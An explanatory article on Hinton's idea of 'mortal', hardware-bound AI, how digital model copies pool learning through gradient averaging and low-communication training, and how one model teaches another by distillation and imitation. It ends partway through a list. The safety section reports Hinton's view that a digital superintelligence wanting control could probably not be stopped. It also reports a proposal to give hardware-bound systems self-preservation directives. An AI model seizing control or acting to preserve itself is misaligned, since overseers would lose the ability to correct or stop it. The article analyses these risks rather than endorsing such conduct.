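# How AI that cannot be copied could still share what it learns: distillation, imitation and language

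## Why hardware-bound AI cannot copy what it has learned

Hardware-bound AI is AI whose learned settings work only on the device that learned them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this "mortal computation" because what the device has learned is lost when the device breaks. The AI systems in wide use today, including chatbots such as ChatGPT, are digital, so an engineer can copy everything they have learned to a file and run it on another machine.

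Hinton first became interested in hardware-bound AI because he hoped it could run on far less power. Digital systems can pool what they learn by combining their files, but hardware-bound devices would have to teach one another much as people do, by example and by language. Some of Hinton's remarks suggest that this limitation could also make them less dangerous.

### Weights, outputs and digital copies

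A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between neurons has an adjustable number called a weight. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection it arrived on, then adds up the results. *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning* explains a common type of neuron, which passes the total on if it exceeds a certain level and otherwise passes on nothing. If the level is zero and the inputs 3 and 2 arrive over connections with weights 0.5 and 0.25, the total is 1.5 plus 0.5, so the neuron passes on 2. If the second weight changes to −1, the total falls to −0.5 and the neuron passes on nothing. The weights therefore determine which patterns a neuron responds to.

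Neurons sit in layers, and the numbers that leave the last layer are the network's outputs. In Hinton's example, the network receives pictures, and one output neuron should turn on for a dog and another for a cat. In a language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, the outputs are probabilities for each possible next word. Training feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights a little each time until the outputs are right. No programmer writes a rule for telling dogs from cats. As Hinton explains in the Nobel organisation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in December 2024, people write the program that determines how the network learns, but the structure of the finished system comes from the data. What a network has learned is in its weights, so anyone who can copy the weights can copy the knowledge.

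Copying what an AI has learned is easy on digital machines. A digital chip stores each weight as a string of zeros and ones and runs its transistors at enough power to keep the two distinct, so small differences between transistors do not affect the result. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) explains that each type of processor has an instruction set architecture, a specification of the computations it can carry out. Software refers only to that specification, so two processors that implement the same instructions can differ in size, speed and design and still run the same program with the same weights. Their outputs will also match, apart from small differences in rounding. Hinton calls this kind of knowledge immortal and explains why in a 2022 paper that Kleiner quotes: "The knowledge does not die when the hardware dies."

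### Learning on one particular device

In an analog chip, physical quantities stand for numbers. If a voltage represents the input, and the conductance of a component (how easily current flows through it) represents the weight, then the current is the product of the two. When several components feed one wire, their currents add up, so the chip performs a neuron's multiplications and its sum in one physical step. Stellar Moments' *Living with Alien Beings*, an unofficial summary of a Hinton lecture from January 2026, gives a figure of roughly 256 times fewer bit operations per multiplication. That is presumably 16 times 16, the number of one-bit steps in a long multiplication of two 16-bit numbers. The figure is based on arithmetic, not on energy measurements from a working machine.

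No two analog components are quite alike, so the same setting can produce different weights on different devices. Suppose a connection needs a weight of 0.60. On device A, the component passes 20% more current than its setting implies, so training settles at 0.50. An engineer then enters 0.50 on device B, where the matching component passes 10% too little. The effective weight there is 0.45, a quarter below what the network needs. One such error might do no harm, but a large network has billions of connections, and the errors of each layer feed into the next. Nobody measured the 20% excess on device A. Training adjusted the setting until the output was right, so the learned setting compensates for a flaw specific to that device.

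Hinton wants to exploit hardware flaws rather than just tolerate them. According to Kleiner, the task Hinton described in 2022 uses unknown properties that vary from one piece of hardware to the next, such as how its parts connect and how they distort a signal. Hinton wrote that the resulting weights are "only useful for that specific hardware instance" and that the computation "dies with the hardware".

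This requires an unusual way of learning. Digital networks learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each weight contributed to it. Ororbia, Mali and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* why this is a poor fit for brain-like chips. The error signal has to return through the connections that carried the original signal forward, which the wiring may not allow, and the chip has to store each neuron's activity until the backward calculation reaches it. Hinton's concern is that backpropagation needs a good mathematical model of the chip's computation, which is unavailable if the chip has unknown quirks. Most of the methods in the review adjust each weight using nearby signals, and some use only forward passes. Hinton proposed one of these forward-only methods in the 2022 paper, but he concedes that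 backpropagation scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.

In return, Hinton expects what the Stellar Moments summary calls "energy efficiency and ease of fabrication". Chips use less energy when they don't have to produce reliable zeros and ones. They are also easier to make if each one learns to work around its own defects, because they no longer have to be identical. *We will see a completely new type of computer*, a press report, quotes Hinton as saying that people could even "grow" such computers and do without expensive chip plants, though this remains speculation.

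In the abstract for a May 2023 lecture, recorded in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), Hinton wrote that a younger analog computer can acquire an older one's knowledge by mimicking its outputs, but that education is "a slow and painful process". He used the same words in another lecture abstract later that year. Digital agents can instead each study different data and then average their weight changes.

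### What "mortal" means exactly

Hinton's description is informal, and Kleiner has tried to turn it into a definition. He proposes that a computation is immortal if and only if it can be built from some class of reference computations by putting them in order and feeding the results of some into others, and mortal otherwise. The reference computations are typically a processor's instructions. A program counts as immortal because it is a sequence of instructions that any processor of the right type can carry out. Kleiner needs the definition for an argument about consciousness, but it is also the most precise statement available of what Hinton's term might mean.

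The definition is purely negative, and Kleiner acknowledges that there is no constructive one yet. In a note, he distinguishes an epistemic from an ontic reading of Hinton. On the epistemic reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary one, of the kind that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) performs, but an outside programmer does not know it in full. On the ontic reading, the computation uses physical properties of the hardware that no Turing machine has. If mortality is only a lack of knowledge, an engineer who measured every quirk of a device might be able to copy what it has learned to other hardware. Measurement might never be enough if the computation depends on physical properties that no Turing machine has.

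Kleiner considers both readings compatible with his starting assumption that all immortal computations are Turing computations, but his later premises seem to exclude the epistemic reading. He assumes that every Turing computation is realized by some program and that all programs are immortal. Every Turing computation is therefore immortal, however little anybody knows about it, and only a computation that no Turing machine can perform could be mortal. This is much stricter than Hinton's usage, which requires only that a set of weights be useless on another device. Kleiner also leaves open whether immortal computations could realize a mortal one, which would mean that a digital machine could do the same thing as a hardware-bound device.

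Alexander Ororbia, who also works on brain-inspired learning, takes a position closer to the ontic reading. In his contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), he describes mortal computation as inseparable from its physical substrate, which he compares to an animal's anatomy. He would build such systems around basic directives, such as preserving their own identity and organization. On this view, there is no software to extract. The safety question is whether someone can make a second working copy at a reasonable cost, so it does not require so strong a claim.

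### Degrees of copying

In that practical sense, copying is a matter of degree. Digital weights can be copied exactly, even when a company locks them to particular machines. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) surveys the industry's efforts to lock weights this way, which is also called hardware binding. A company can encrypt the weights so that only a protected area inside an authorized chip can decrypt them. The chip company Taalas goes further and burns the weights of one model permanently into silicon, which yields about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, roughly ten times the speed of a graphics processor. Such measures may stop a thief, but the owner still has the original file and can order as many identical chips as the budget allows.

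A digital network's weights can be copied to analog hardware only approximately. *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023) simulates this for memristors, components that keep the electrical resistance they are set to. The test network was tiny, with one hidden layer of eight neurons, and had to separate two half-moon shapes. Over 10,000 simulated transfers with random hardware imperfections, only 18.5% of the test cases were classified correctly in at least 95% of the copies. A network trained with such imperfections gave much more consistent copies. The study compared only one network of each kind, so the percentage illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of its size in larger systems.

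Copying becomes harder when the learning took place on the device itself. *Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (2026) reports on networks that compute with light and were trained to reproduce a set of four-by-four matrices. Settings fitted to one chip reached a relative error of about one in a million on that chip but did not transfer reliably to others. Of the four methods compared, training on the average error over 16 sampled chips at once gave the lowest mean error on unseen chips at every level of manufacturing variation.

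*Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024) takes a different approach to the same problem, looking for settings that still work when they shift a little. It reports reliable transfer between devices for three types of physical network. It also notes that heat and misalignment can invalidate a trained model on its own device, so hardware-bound knowledge may be lost even without being moved.

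In principle, both remedies sacrifice some performance, because settings that work on every chip cannot exploit the peculiarities of one, as Hinton proposes to do. It is unclear how much performance is lost. In the sharpness-aware experiments, networks trained in simulation outperformed networks trained on the device, which suggests that the peculiarities helped little at this scale. A device that gained a lot from its peculiarities should be harder to copy, but this is an inference that none of these small experiments tests.

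Sometimes chips share only their hyperparameters, the settings that govern how they learn. *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation* (2018) swapped hyperparameters among three analog chips. Each chip ran 200 trials of 50,000 learning steps with each of the three sets. All nine combinations learned to play a simple game about equally well, and the paper concludes that the chips can serve as drop-in replacements for one another. That holds for the hyperparameters, but each chip still had to learn the game itself.

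### The safety argument

If hardware-bound AI really cannot be copied in any usable way, one can argue for its safety as follows:

1. The weights of a hardware-bound AI cannot be moved to another device.
2. The channels that remain, such as mimicking outputs, watching actions and reading text, are much narrower than the direct sharing of weights.
3. Narrower channels slow the pooling of knowledge and are easier to watch.
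4. Hardware-bound AI is therefore safer than digital AI in this respect.

Hinton holds that hardware-bound AI cannot copy its weights to other hardware and that the remaining ways to share what it has learned are slow. When he connects this to safety, he usually presents the ability of digital AI to share weights as a reason to fear it. In the later of the two 2023 abstracts, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, he says weight sharing lets chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. He infers that digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people, and adds that people could probably not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. In interviews with Steven Bartlett (transcript published by The Singju Post) and with Joshua Rothman for The New Yorker's *It's Far Too Late to Stop Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton confirms that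 this comparison between digital and biological minds changed his view of the risk.

AI that cannot share efficiently is not necessarily safe, since efficient sharing may be only one of several dangers. Hinton seems to have concluded only that it would be safer. According to *Geoffrey Hinton Has a New Idea For AI Safety*, a second-hand account from the software company Weights & Biases, he has proposed analog computing as a safeguard because differences between devices would hinder the unchecked spread of AI capabilities. In his Nobel interview, he also called it "crazy" that companies release the weights of large models, which others can then adapt for harmful purposes. A hardware-bound system would have no such weights to release.

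The claim that narrower channels are easier to watch has no comparable backer. None of Hinton's remarks above contains it, so the full four-step argument is an inference from his views and should not be credited to him. The closest argument comes from the website Keep the Future Human, which points out that software spreads at almost no cost while regulators can count and audit hardware. If an AI could not leave its device, a register of devices would also be a register of AIs. That register would show regulators where the systems are, but not what they teach one another.

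Digital systems may also be easier to examine. In his Nobel interview, Hinton was fairly relaxed about biased AI because testers can freeze a model's weights and measure how much it discriminates, whereas people behave differently once they notice they are being measured. Freezing the weights is straightforward when they are stored in a file. It would be harder on an analog device whose settings drift with temperature, and testers could not make a spare copy to experiment on.

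The conclusion also holds only "in this respect". A commenter in a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Mortal efficient analog hardware*, objected that hardware of this kind seems much more likely to exceed human intelligence per watt in the near term. The energy savings that make mortal computation attractive could then lead to more capable systems sooner, even if each of them had to be taught separately.

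## How digital copies pool what they learn

Companies train a large language model by running many copies of it at once on different text. The copies pool what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Hinton called this "very democratic" in a 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*.

### One round of averaging

A round has four steps:

1. Every machine loads the same weights.
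2. Each copy receives different training data and computes its gradient, the list of small changes to the weights that its data call for.
3. The machines exchange their gradients and average them, one weight at a time.
4. Every copy applies the average, so all copies hold identical weights again.

Take two copies of a network that has only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
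| Shared starting point | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Change from copy A's data | +0.04 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Change from copy B's data | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.06 |
| Average change | +0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |
| New weights in both copies | 0.53 | −0.20 | 0.77 |

Training on either set of data would raise the first weight, so the average raises it too. Only B's data affect the third weight, but averaging changes it in both copies, so A gains from text it has never processed. The change is half as large as B's data alone would produce. The two sets of data would move the second weight by equal amounts in opposite directions, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

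Copies can split a batch of training examples and still learn what one machine would learn from the whole batch, provided they average their gradients at every step. This works because the gradient for a batch is itself an average over its examples, so averaging the gradients of two equal batches gives the gradient for both together. Engineers call this data parallelism. The copies must communicate constantly. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) puts the interval between exchanges in standard training at a few hundred milliseconds.

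### Why the copies need a common starting point

Averaging combines the weights that sit in the same position in each copy, so the copies need the same architecture (the same arrangement of layers and connections). A shared architecture is not enough, because two such networks can store the same knowledge in different positions.

Suppose networks P and Q learn separately to subtract one input from another and double the result. For inputs of 3 and 1, the answer is 4. In P, an upper neuron doubles the first input to 6 and a lower neuron doubles the second to 2. The output neuron weights these by 1 and −1 and adds them to get 4. In Q the roles are swapped, so the upper neuron produces 2, the lower neuron produces 6, and output weights of −1 and 1 again give 4. Averaging the weights of P and Q gives a network in which both neurons add the two inputs and both output weights are 0, so it outputs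 0 whatever the inputs.

A layer of eight neurons has 40,320 equivalent orderings, and nothing makes two separate training runs end up with the same one. Researchers have tried to match neurons by permutation, reordering one network's neurons to resemble the other's before averaging. This works perfectly in the toy case, where swapping Q's neurons back makes it identical to P. Larger networks may not match as well, because one network can use several neurons to do what another does with one. Douillard and colleagues mention other remedies, such as REPAIR, a method that rescales the activity of matched neurons, but they did not need any.

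They avoided the problem by giving all copies the same starting weights. Research on linear mode connectivity measures the error along a straight line from one network's weights to another's. If the error stays low throughout, the average of the two is a good network. If it rises in between, the rise is called a loss barrier, and the average of P and Q falls on one. In experiments that Douillard and colleagues review, researchers fine-tuned several copies of one pretrained model on different tasks or with different settings and averaged them successfully. The shared starting weights can even be random. When Douillard and colleagues started all copies from the same untrained weights, the final model was only slightly worse than with a pretrained start.

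Hardware-bound devices do not meet these conditions. If their wiring also differs, as in Hinton's scheme, a connection on device A may have no counterpart on device B. Matching neurons between the devices would not help, because an engineer would still have to read out every weight and rewire one of the devices.

The case is less clear for analog chips of one design that differ only slightly, like the photonic chips in the previous section. A change that improves one chip might also improve another a little, but it would help less if each chip's learning depended more on its own quirks.

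### How rarely copies can synchronize

Data parallelism needs constant traffic, which ties it to large data centers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model with 671 billion weights, the size of DeepSeek v3. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, a single exchange would take about eight days. Training needs about 235,000 exchanges, so the whole run would take about 5,000 years.

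DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) reduces the number of exchanges by having each copy train by itself for several hundred steps. The machines then subtract each copy's new weights from the shared starting weights and average the differences. They add momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' changes into the current one, and every copy continues from the result. Plain averaging without momentum performed much worse.

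Douillard and colleagues tested this with eight copies of a 150-million-weight model that synchronized every 500 steps. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same computation and 500 times the traffic. A single model trained for eight times as many steps, and so for eight times as long, reached 14.72. Training copies in parallel therefore saves time, but the shared model learns somewhat less from each copy's data than it would in sequence.

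The method still worked well when copies synchronized rarely. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9%. When each copy had a 50% chance of missing each exchange, perplexity rose by 2.1%. Adding more copies soon brought much smaller gains. Going from one copy to eight lowered perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02, but going from eight to 64 lowered it only to 14.96. Epoch AI cites later research in which going from one node (a participating machine or cluster) to eight reduced performance as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 nodes would need about six times the computation of a centralized one.

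Engineers can also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that participants trained over ordinary internet connections. For every block of 4,096 values, a participant sends only the 64 largest, each rounded to two bits, with another 12 bits to record its position in the block. That makes 896 bits, about 146 times less than the 131,072 that the full block takes up at 32 bits per value. The participant adds most of what it did not send to the next message, so small but persistent changes get through eventually. Since the participants also synchronized only every 30 steps, the traffic fell to roughly 1/4,400 of what uncompressed data parallelism would require.

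Compression can make the trained model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compares DiLoCo with a compressed version, both synchronizing every 128 steps. With two nodes, compression cut traffic from 94 gigabytes to 6.7 and hardly changed perplexity (35.35 without compression, 35.48 with it). With four nodes, it cut traffic from 141 gigabytes to 16.8, but perplexity was clearly worse (33.33 without compression, 35.48 with it).

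Several successors to DiLoCo change when the copies synchronize or how closely they have to agree. *AutoLoCo* (2026) adapts the interval during training and cuts communication by another 27%. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) requires only approximate agreement, and *NoLoCo* (2025) never explicitly synchronizes all the weights. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) divides the model into 24 fragments and updates one at every step. A central program collects that fragment from whichever copies are ready, gives more weight to copies that have processed more text, and sends back the result. No copy waits for a slow or broken one, so the copies' weights may differ somewhat at any moment.

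Google tested training without waiting for every copy on a mix of two generations of its own chips, where the slowest group trailed the fastest by 18%. The model scored about as well as one trained on the same chips with waiting. Physical differences between digital chips are therefore only an inconvenience for weight sharing, because a stored weight means the same on all of them.

The quality of models trained this way is still somewhat disputed. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most studies compare perplexity and seldom test the model after fine-tuning. According to Google's paper, that study found its version of DiLoCo worse than data parallelism. Google's own results were better. A model of 5 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens by eight decoupled copies, averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, against 70.1 for data parallelism. After fine-tuning, it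 scored much higher on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8) and lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4). Gaps of that size in both directions suggest that the fine-tuned scores are noisy, so they support only rough parity.

### The largest runs over ordinary connections

Several groups have used these techniques to train models across separate sites. Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with two earlier runs, INTELLECT-1 from 2024 and Consilience from 2025. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, describes a fourth run in which, unlike in the other three, no node holds a whole copy of the model. Each node computes a few layers and passes the results on, so consumer graphics cards can take part.

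| Run | Weights | Training text | Participants | Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | up to 14 approved nodes | about 8.3 minutes after every 38 minutes of training |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | approved nodes only | compressed, at every step |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | open to all, up to 20 per round | about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of training |
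| Pluralis-8B (*Agora*) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | open to all, 330 nodes over 40 days | continuous, between layers |

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest collaborative run of its kind. That depends on which runs count, since *DiLoCoX* (2025) reports pre-training a model of 107 billion weights over a network of one gigabit per second. Participation in Covenant-72B was open, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 processors, which are data-center hardware.

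Covenant-72B did slightly better than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model from 2023, on the knowledge test MMLU (67.1% against 65.6%). It did worse on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense sentence completion (80.6% against 84.3%). The comparison is rough, because LLaMA-2-70B trained on nearly twice as much text and the two models differ in data and methods. Still, the results show that copies in different places can pool their learning well enough to produce a competent model of that size.

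None of these runs is close to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than models such as xAI's Grok 4. By the usual rule of six operations per weight and token, Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs. Epoch AI finds that decentralized runs have grown about 20-fold per year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, but doubts that they will catch up this decade, more because it is difficult to gather enough chips than because bandwidth is limited.

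Large companies have better connections. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google trained a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States over links of two to five gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In simulations with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data parallelism. Electricity supply is part of the incentive to train across several sites. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build larger single sites first.

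### Whether the sharing is instant

A critic in the Korean online newspaper OhmyNews quotes Hinton as saying that digital agents share what they know "instantly". Hinton compares this to 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learned something, everybody else automatically knew it". The critic grants that specialists would understand such remarks correctly but thinks they mislead the public. The critic objects that copies on different machines do not compute exactly the same thing, that one copy's experience may call for raising a weight that another's calls for lowering, and, above all, that deployed language models do not update their weights as they work.

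The point about exactness is correct but matters little for pooling. Decoupled DiLoCo successfully merges copies that differ by many steps of training, and those differences are far larger than rounding errors.

Copies also routinely make opposing changes. Douillard and colleagues tested the effect of such changes by sorting the training text by content and giving each copy a different cluster. The copies' changes became less alike, but the final model was about as good as when every copy received a random mixture.

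Averaging does not preserve every lesson. If one copy's data call for a change of 0.06 in a weight and the data of 9,999 others call for none, the weight moves by 0.000006. The other copies would hardly know what that copy had learned unless the lesson came up repeatedly or the system counted it more heavily. Douillard and colleagues measured a milder form of this dilution. With sorted text, the size of the averaged change fell with the square root of the number of copies, so four times as many copies would halve it. Google's decoupled version averages the size and direction of the changes separately, which improved results with larger numbers of copies.

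Hinton's description therefore fits training much better than use. Copies training in a data center exchange changes several times a second, so each soon benefits from all the text the others have processed. That text comes mostly from prepared collections, and the runs in the table above trained on such collections, not on conversations with users. According to the critic, a chatbot learns mainly when its maker prepares a new version. It appears to learn during a conversation because the system stores earlier messages and feeds them back in, but its weights don't change.

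The critic goes too far in concluding that continual learning across deployed copies is close to impossible in principle. Part of the argument relies on a chatbot's answers about the world's computing capacity, which are poor evidence. The DiLoCo results suggest that merging would not be the main obstacle, because copies can train on different material for hundreds of steps and still be combined.

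Other obstacles are more serious. A model that trains only on new material tends to lose some of what it knew, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Lidin and colleagues guarded against it by mixing in old text, which made up about 25% of the data in the last phase of pre-training and 20% in the second stage of fine-tuning. Conversations would also need screening, because some users joke, make mistakes or deliberately mislead. Covenant-72B's organizers faced a similar problem with weight changes submitted by strangers. In each round, they scored a sample of the submissions by whether they improved the model's predictions, and left out those that looked poor or copied. A company that learned continually from millions of conversations would need comparable checks, and nobody in these experiments tried that.

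Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, comes closer to Hinton's picture. In INTELLECT-2, a run that Epoch AI describes, more than 800 nodes helped improve a model of 32 billion weights. Many of them used copies of the model to write solutions to problems. These copies shared their experience as text, and only a smaller group of machines turned the scored solutions into weight changes and sent out the new weights. In this kind of training, the copies writing solutions were often two to five updates behind, but the training still succeeded.

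Developers can also merge copies that have trained separately for much longer. One approach fully trains each copy on its own subject and then averages them once. Douillard and colleagues note that merging once at the end of training works worse than merging regularly, and that a more elaborate merging rule did slightly worse in their setting than a plain average. All these methods rely on a common ancestor, so they suit teams that start from the same published model but offer little to teams that trained their models from scratch.

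Deployed copies can share a lesson most quickly through written notes, without changing their weights. If one copy writes down that a certain website requires a certain format, and the developer's system shows that note to the others, they can all use it in their next task. This comes close to Hinton's "instantly", but each copy has to read the note again whenever it needs the lesson, and a note can hold only what can be put into words. Sharing notes requires no shared weights or common starting point, so hardware-bound devices could do it too.

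## How one device can teach another

A device that cannot pass on its weights can still teach another device in three ways through its behavior. In distillation, the student receives the teacher's outputs, such as an 88% probability that a picture shows a dog. In imitation learning, it receives a record of what the teacher did in each situation, such as steering left where the road bent. In teaching by language, it receives a description, such as "wolves have longer legs than most dogs".

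The channels overlap for language models because all their output is text. The word "left" can be a prediction for a student to match, a command that moves a robot, or part of an explanation. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) treats predictions and commands alike, as choices that a model makes in some state. In text, the state is everything written so far and the choice is the next word.

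### Learning from outputs

Distillation can let differently built devices teach one another, but engineers developed it to make networks smaller. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to transfer what a large network, or a group of networks, had learned to one small enough to serve many users cheaply. They suggest that researchers may have neglected this option because they tend to identify a network's knowledge with its weights. They propose treating knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. By that definition, networks P and Q in the previous section have the same knowledge, although averaging their weights destroys it. P could teach Q that inputs of 3 and 1 give 4 without specifying which of P's neurons doubled which input.

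A network that classifies pictures first computes a raw score for each possible answer, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ [exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + …]

Here zᵢ is the logit of answer i, exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum covers all possible answers. T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising T spreads the probability more evenly.

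Suppose a teacher's logits for a picture are 5 for dog, 3 for wolf and −2 for car. At temperature 1, their exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 0.14, which add up to 168.6, so the probability of dog is 148.4 ÷ 168.6, or 0.88. At temperature 4, the logits are first divided by 4, giving 1.25, 0.75 and −0.5, and the same calculation then produces probabilities that are closer together.

| | Dog | Wolf | Car |
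|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5 | 3 | −2 |
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Soft label at temperature 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Soft label at temperature 4 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

The hard label identifies the picture only as a dog. The soft label also shows that this dog looks rather like a wolf and hardly at all like a car. Another picture might show a dog that looks more like a fox, so over many pictures the student learns how the classes resemble one another. Hinton and his co-authors give the example of a BMW, which a network is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck but far less likely still to mistake for a carrot.

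A good network that reads handwritten digits may give one 2 a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. For another 2, the probabilities may be reversed. These numbers indicate which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, but they are so close to zero that they barely affect training at temperature 1. A higher temperature makes the differences between them large enough to learn from.

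The student trains at the same high temperature, and its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

KL(teacher ‖ student) = sum over all answers of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's. The divergence is zero if p and q are equal for every answer and positive otherwise. Hinton and colleagues use a closely related loss, cross-entropy. Song and Zheng show that cross-entropy equals the KL divergence plus the entropy (the spread) of the teacher's probabilities. Training the student does not change the teacher's entropy, so minimizing either loss has the same effect.

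A student with logits of 4 for dog, 1 for wolf and 1 for car has probabilities of 0.51, 0.24 and 0.24 at temperature 4, and its divergence from the teacher is 0.076. Training moves each logit against its gradient, which is the student's probability minus the teacher's, divided by the temperature. With a step size of 1, that raises dog by 0.012 and wolf by 0.024 and lowers car by 0.036. The hard label, at temperature 1, would raise dog by 0.091 and lower wolf and car by 0.045 each, so the student would not learn that a wolf is more like a dog than a car is.

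If the true answers are available, engineers can train the student on them as well as on the soft labels. The gradients from the soft labels shrink roughly in proportion to 1/T², where T is the temperature, so engineers multiply the soft-label part by T² to keep the balance. Hinton and his co-authors usually got the best results when the true answers had much less weight than the soft labels. A small student can rarely match the teacher exactly, so it helps if its errors lean towards the right answer.

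At very high temperatures, distillation trains the student to match the teacher's logits. The loss is then half the squared difference between the two networks' logits, after subtracting each network's average logit for each picture. Lower temperatures give very little weight to very negative logits, which may be noise or may contain useful information. In tests on handwritten digits, the best temperature depended on the student's size. All temperatures above 8 worked about equally well for students with 300 or more neurons per layer, but a student with only 30 per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

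One of these tests shows how much a student can learn from the small probabilities. Hinton and his co-authors removed every 3 from the student's training pictures, so it could learn about 3s only from the probability of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. The student then answered "3" too rarely. After they raised a single setting that controls how readily it gives that answer, it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. They used the test pictures to choose the size of that adjustment, so the figure is somewhat inflated.

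### How much of the output the student sees

A student that learns from hard labels needs only the teacher's answers. For a language model, the labels are text that the teacher wrote, and training treats each word as the only right answer at its position. Anyone who can use a chatbot can collect such labels.

*Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Unceta, Nin and Pujol, 2020) studies the strictest case, in which the original training data are lost, the classifier's internals are secret, and it returns only its chosen class. The method is to make up inputs, label them with the classifier, and train the copy on the results. The classifier can label any input and always gives the same input the same label, so the supply of consistent examples is unlimited. In theory, a copy with enough capacity could therefore match the original without loss. In practice the number of examples is finite, so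 the choice of inputs matters. A copy trained only on typical inputs may behave quite differently from the original near the boundary between two classes if few typical inputs lie there.

Hard labels can also approximate soft ones if the teacher picks its answers at random according to its probabilities. If the teacher in the example labeled the same picture 100 times, it would output "dog" about 88 times and "wolf" about 12 times. It would output "car" only about once in 1,250 answers, so this is a slow way to learn the small probabilities.

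With soft labels, the student receives the probability of every possible answer. For a language model, that is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them, at every position in the text. Chatbot users do not normally see these probabilities. The two models also need a common vocabulary so that their probabilities can be compared. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), a study of how unwanted preferences pass from one model to another, dealt with mismatched vocabularies by computing the loss only over the tokens that both models shared.

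One variant saves data by keeping only the teacher's K most likely answers. Engineers then have to decide how to handle the remaining probability, which affects what the student learns. If K is 1 in the example above, only the 0.88 for dog is kept. Rescaling the kept probabilities to add up to one turns it into 1.0, which is the hard label. Pooling everything else into a category called "other" preserves the teacher's 12% doubt, but not the fact that it concerned wolves. Tang and colleagues dropped the remaining terms from the loss without rescaling.

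### Learning from actions

Imitation learning works like learning from hard labels, except that the student's choices affect what it sees next. Mistaking a dog for a wolf doesn't change the next picture a classifier gets, but steering toward the edge of the road changes what a driver sees next.

A student that learns from recorded demonstrations trains on pairs of situations and actions, such as a camera image and the steering angle the teacher chose. A good teacher rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings seldom show how to recover. One mistake can therefore take the student into situations it never saw in training, where it is likely to make more mistakes, a problem known as compounding error.

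Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the student errs with probability ε in situations the teacher would encounter, and the task takes T steps, the number of extra mistakes can grow with T²ε. If ε is one in a thousand and the task takes 100 steps, a student whose mistakes didn't affect later steps would make 0.1 mistakes on average. If every step after the first mistake also went wrong, it would make about 5. Over 200 steps, the averages would be 0.2 and about 19, so doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of mistakes in the second case.

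Ross and his co-authors propose a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The teacher performs the task, and the student trains on the recording.
2. The student performs the task itself.
3. For every situation the student got into, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken.
4. The student trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

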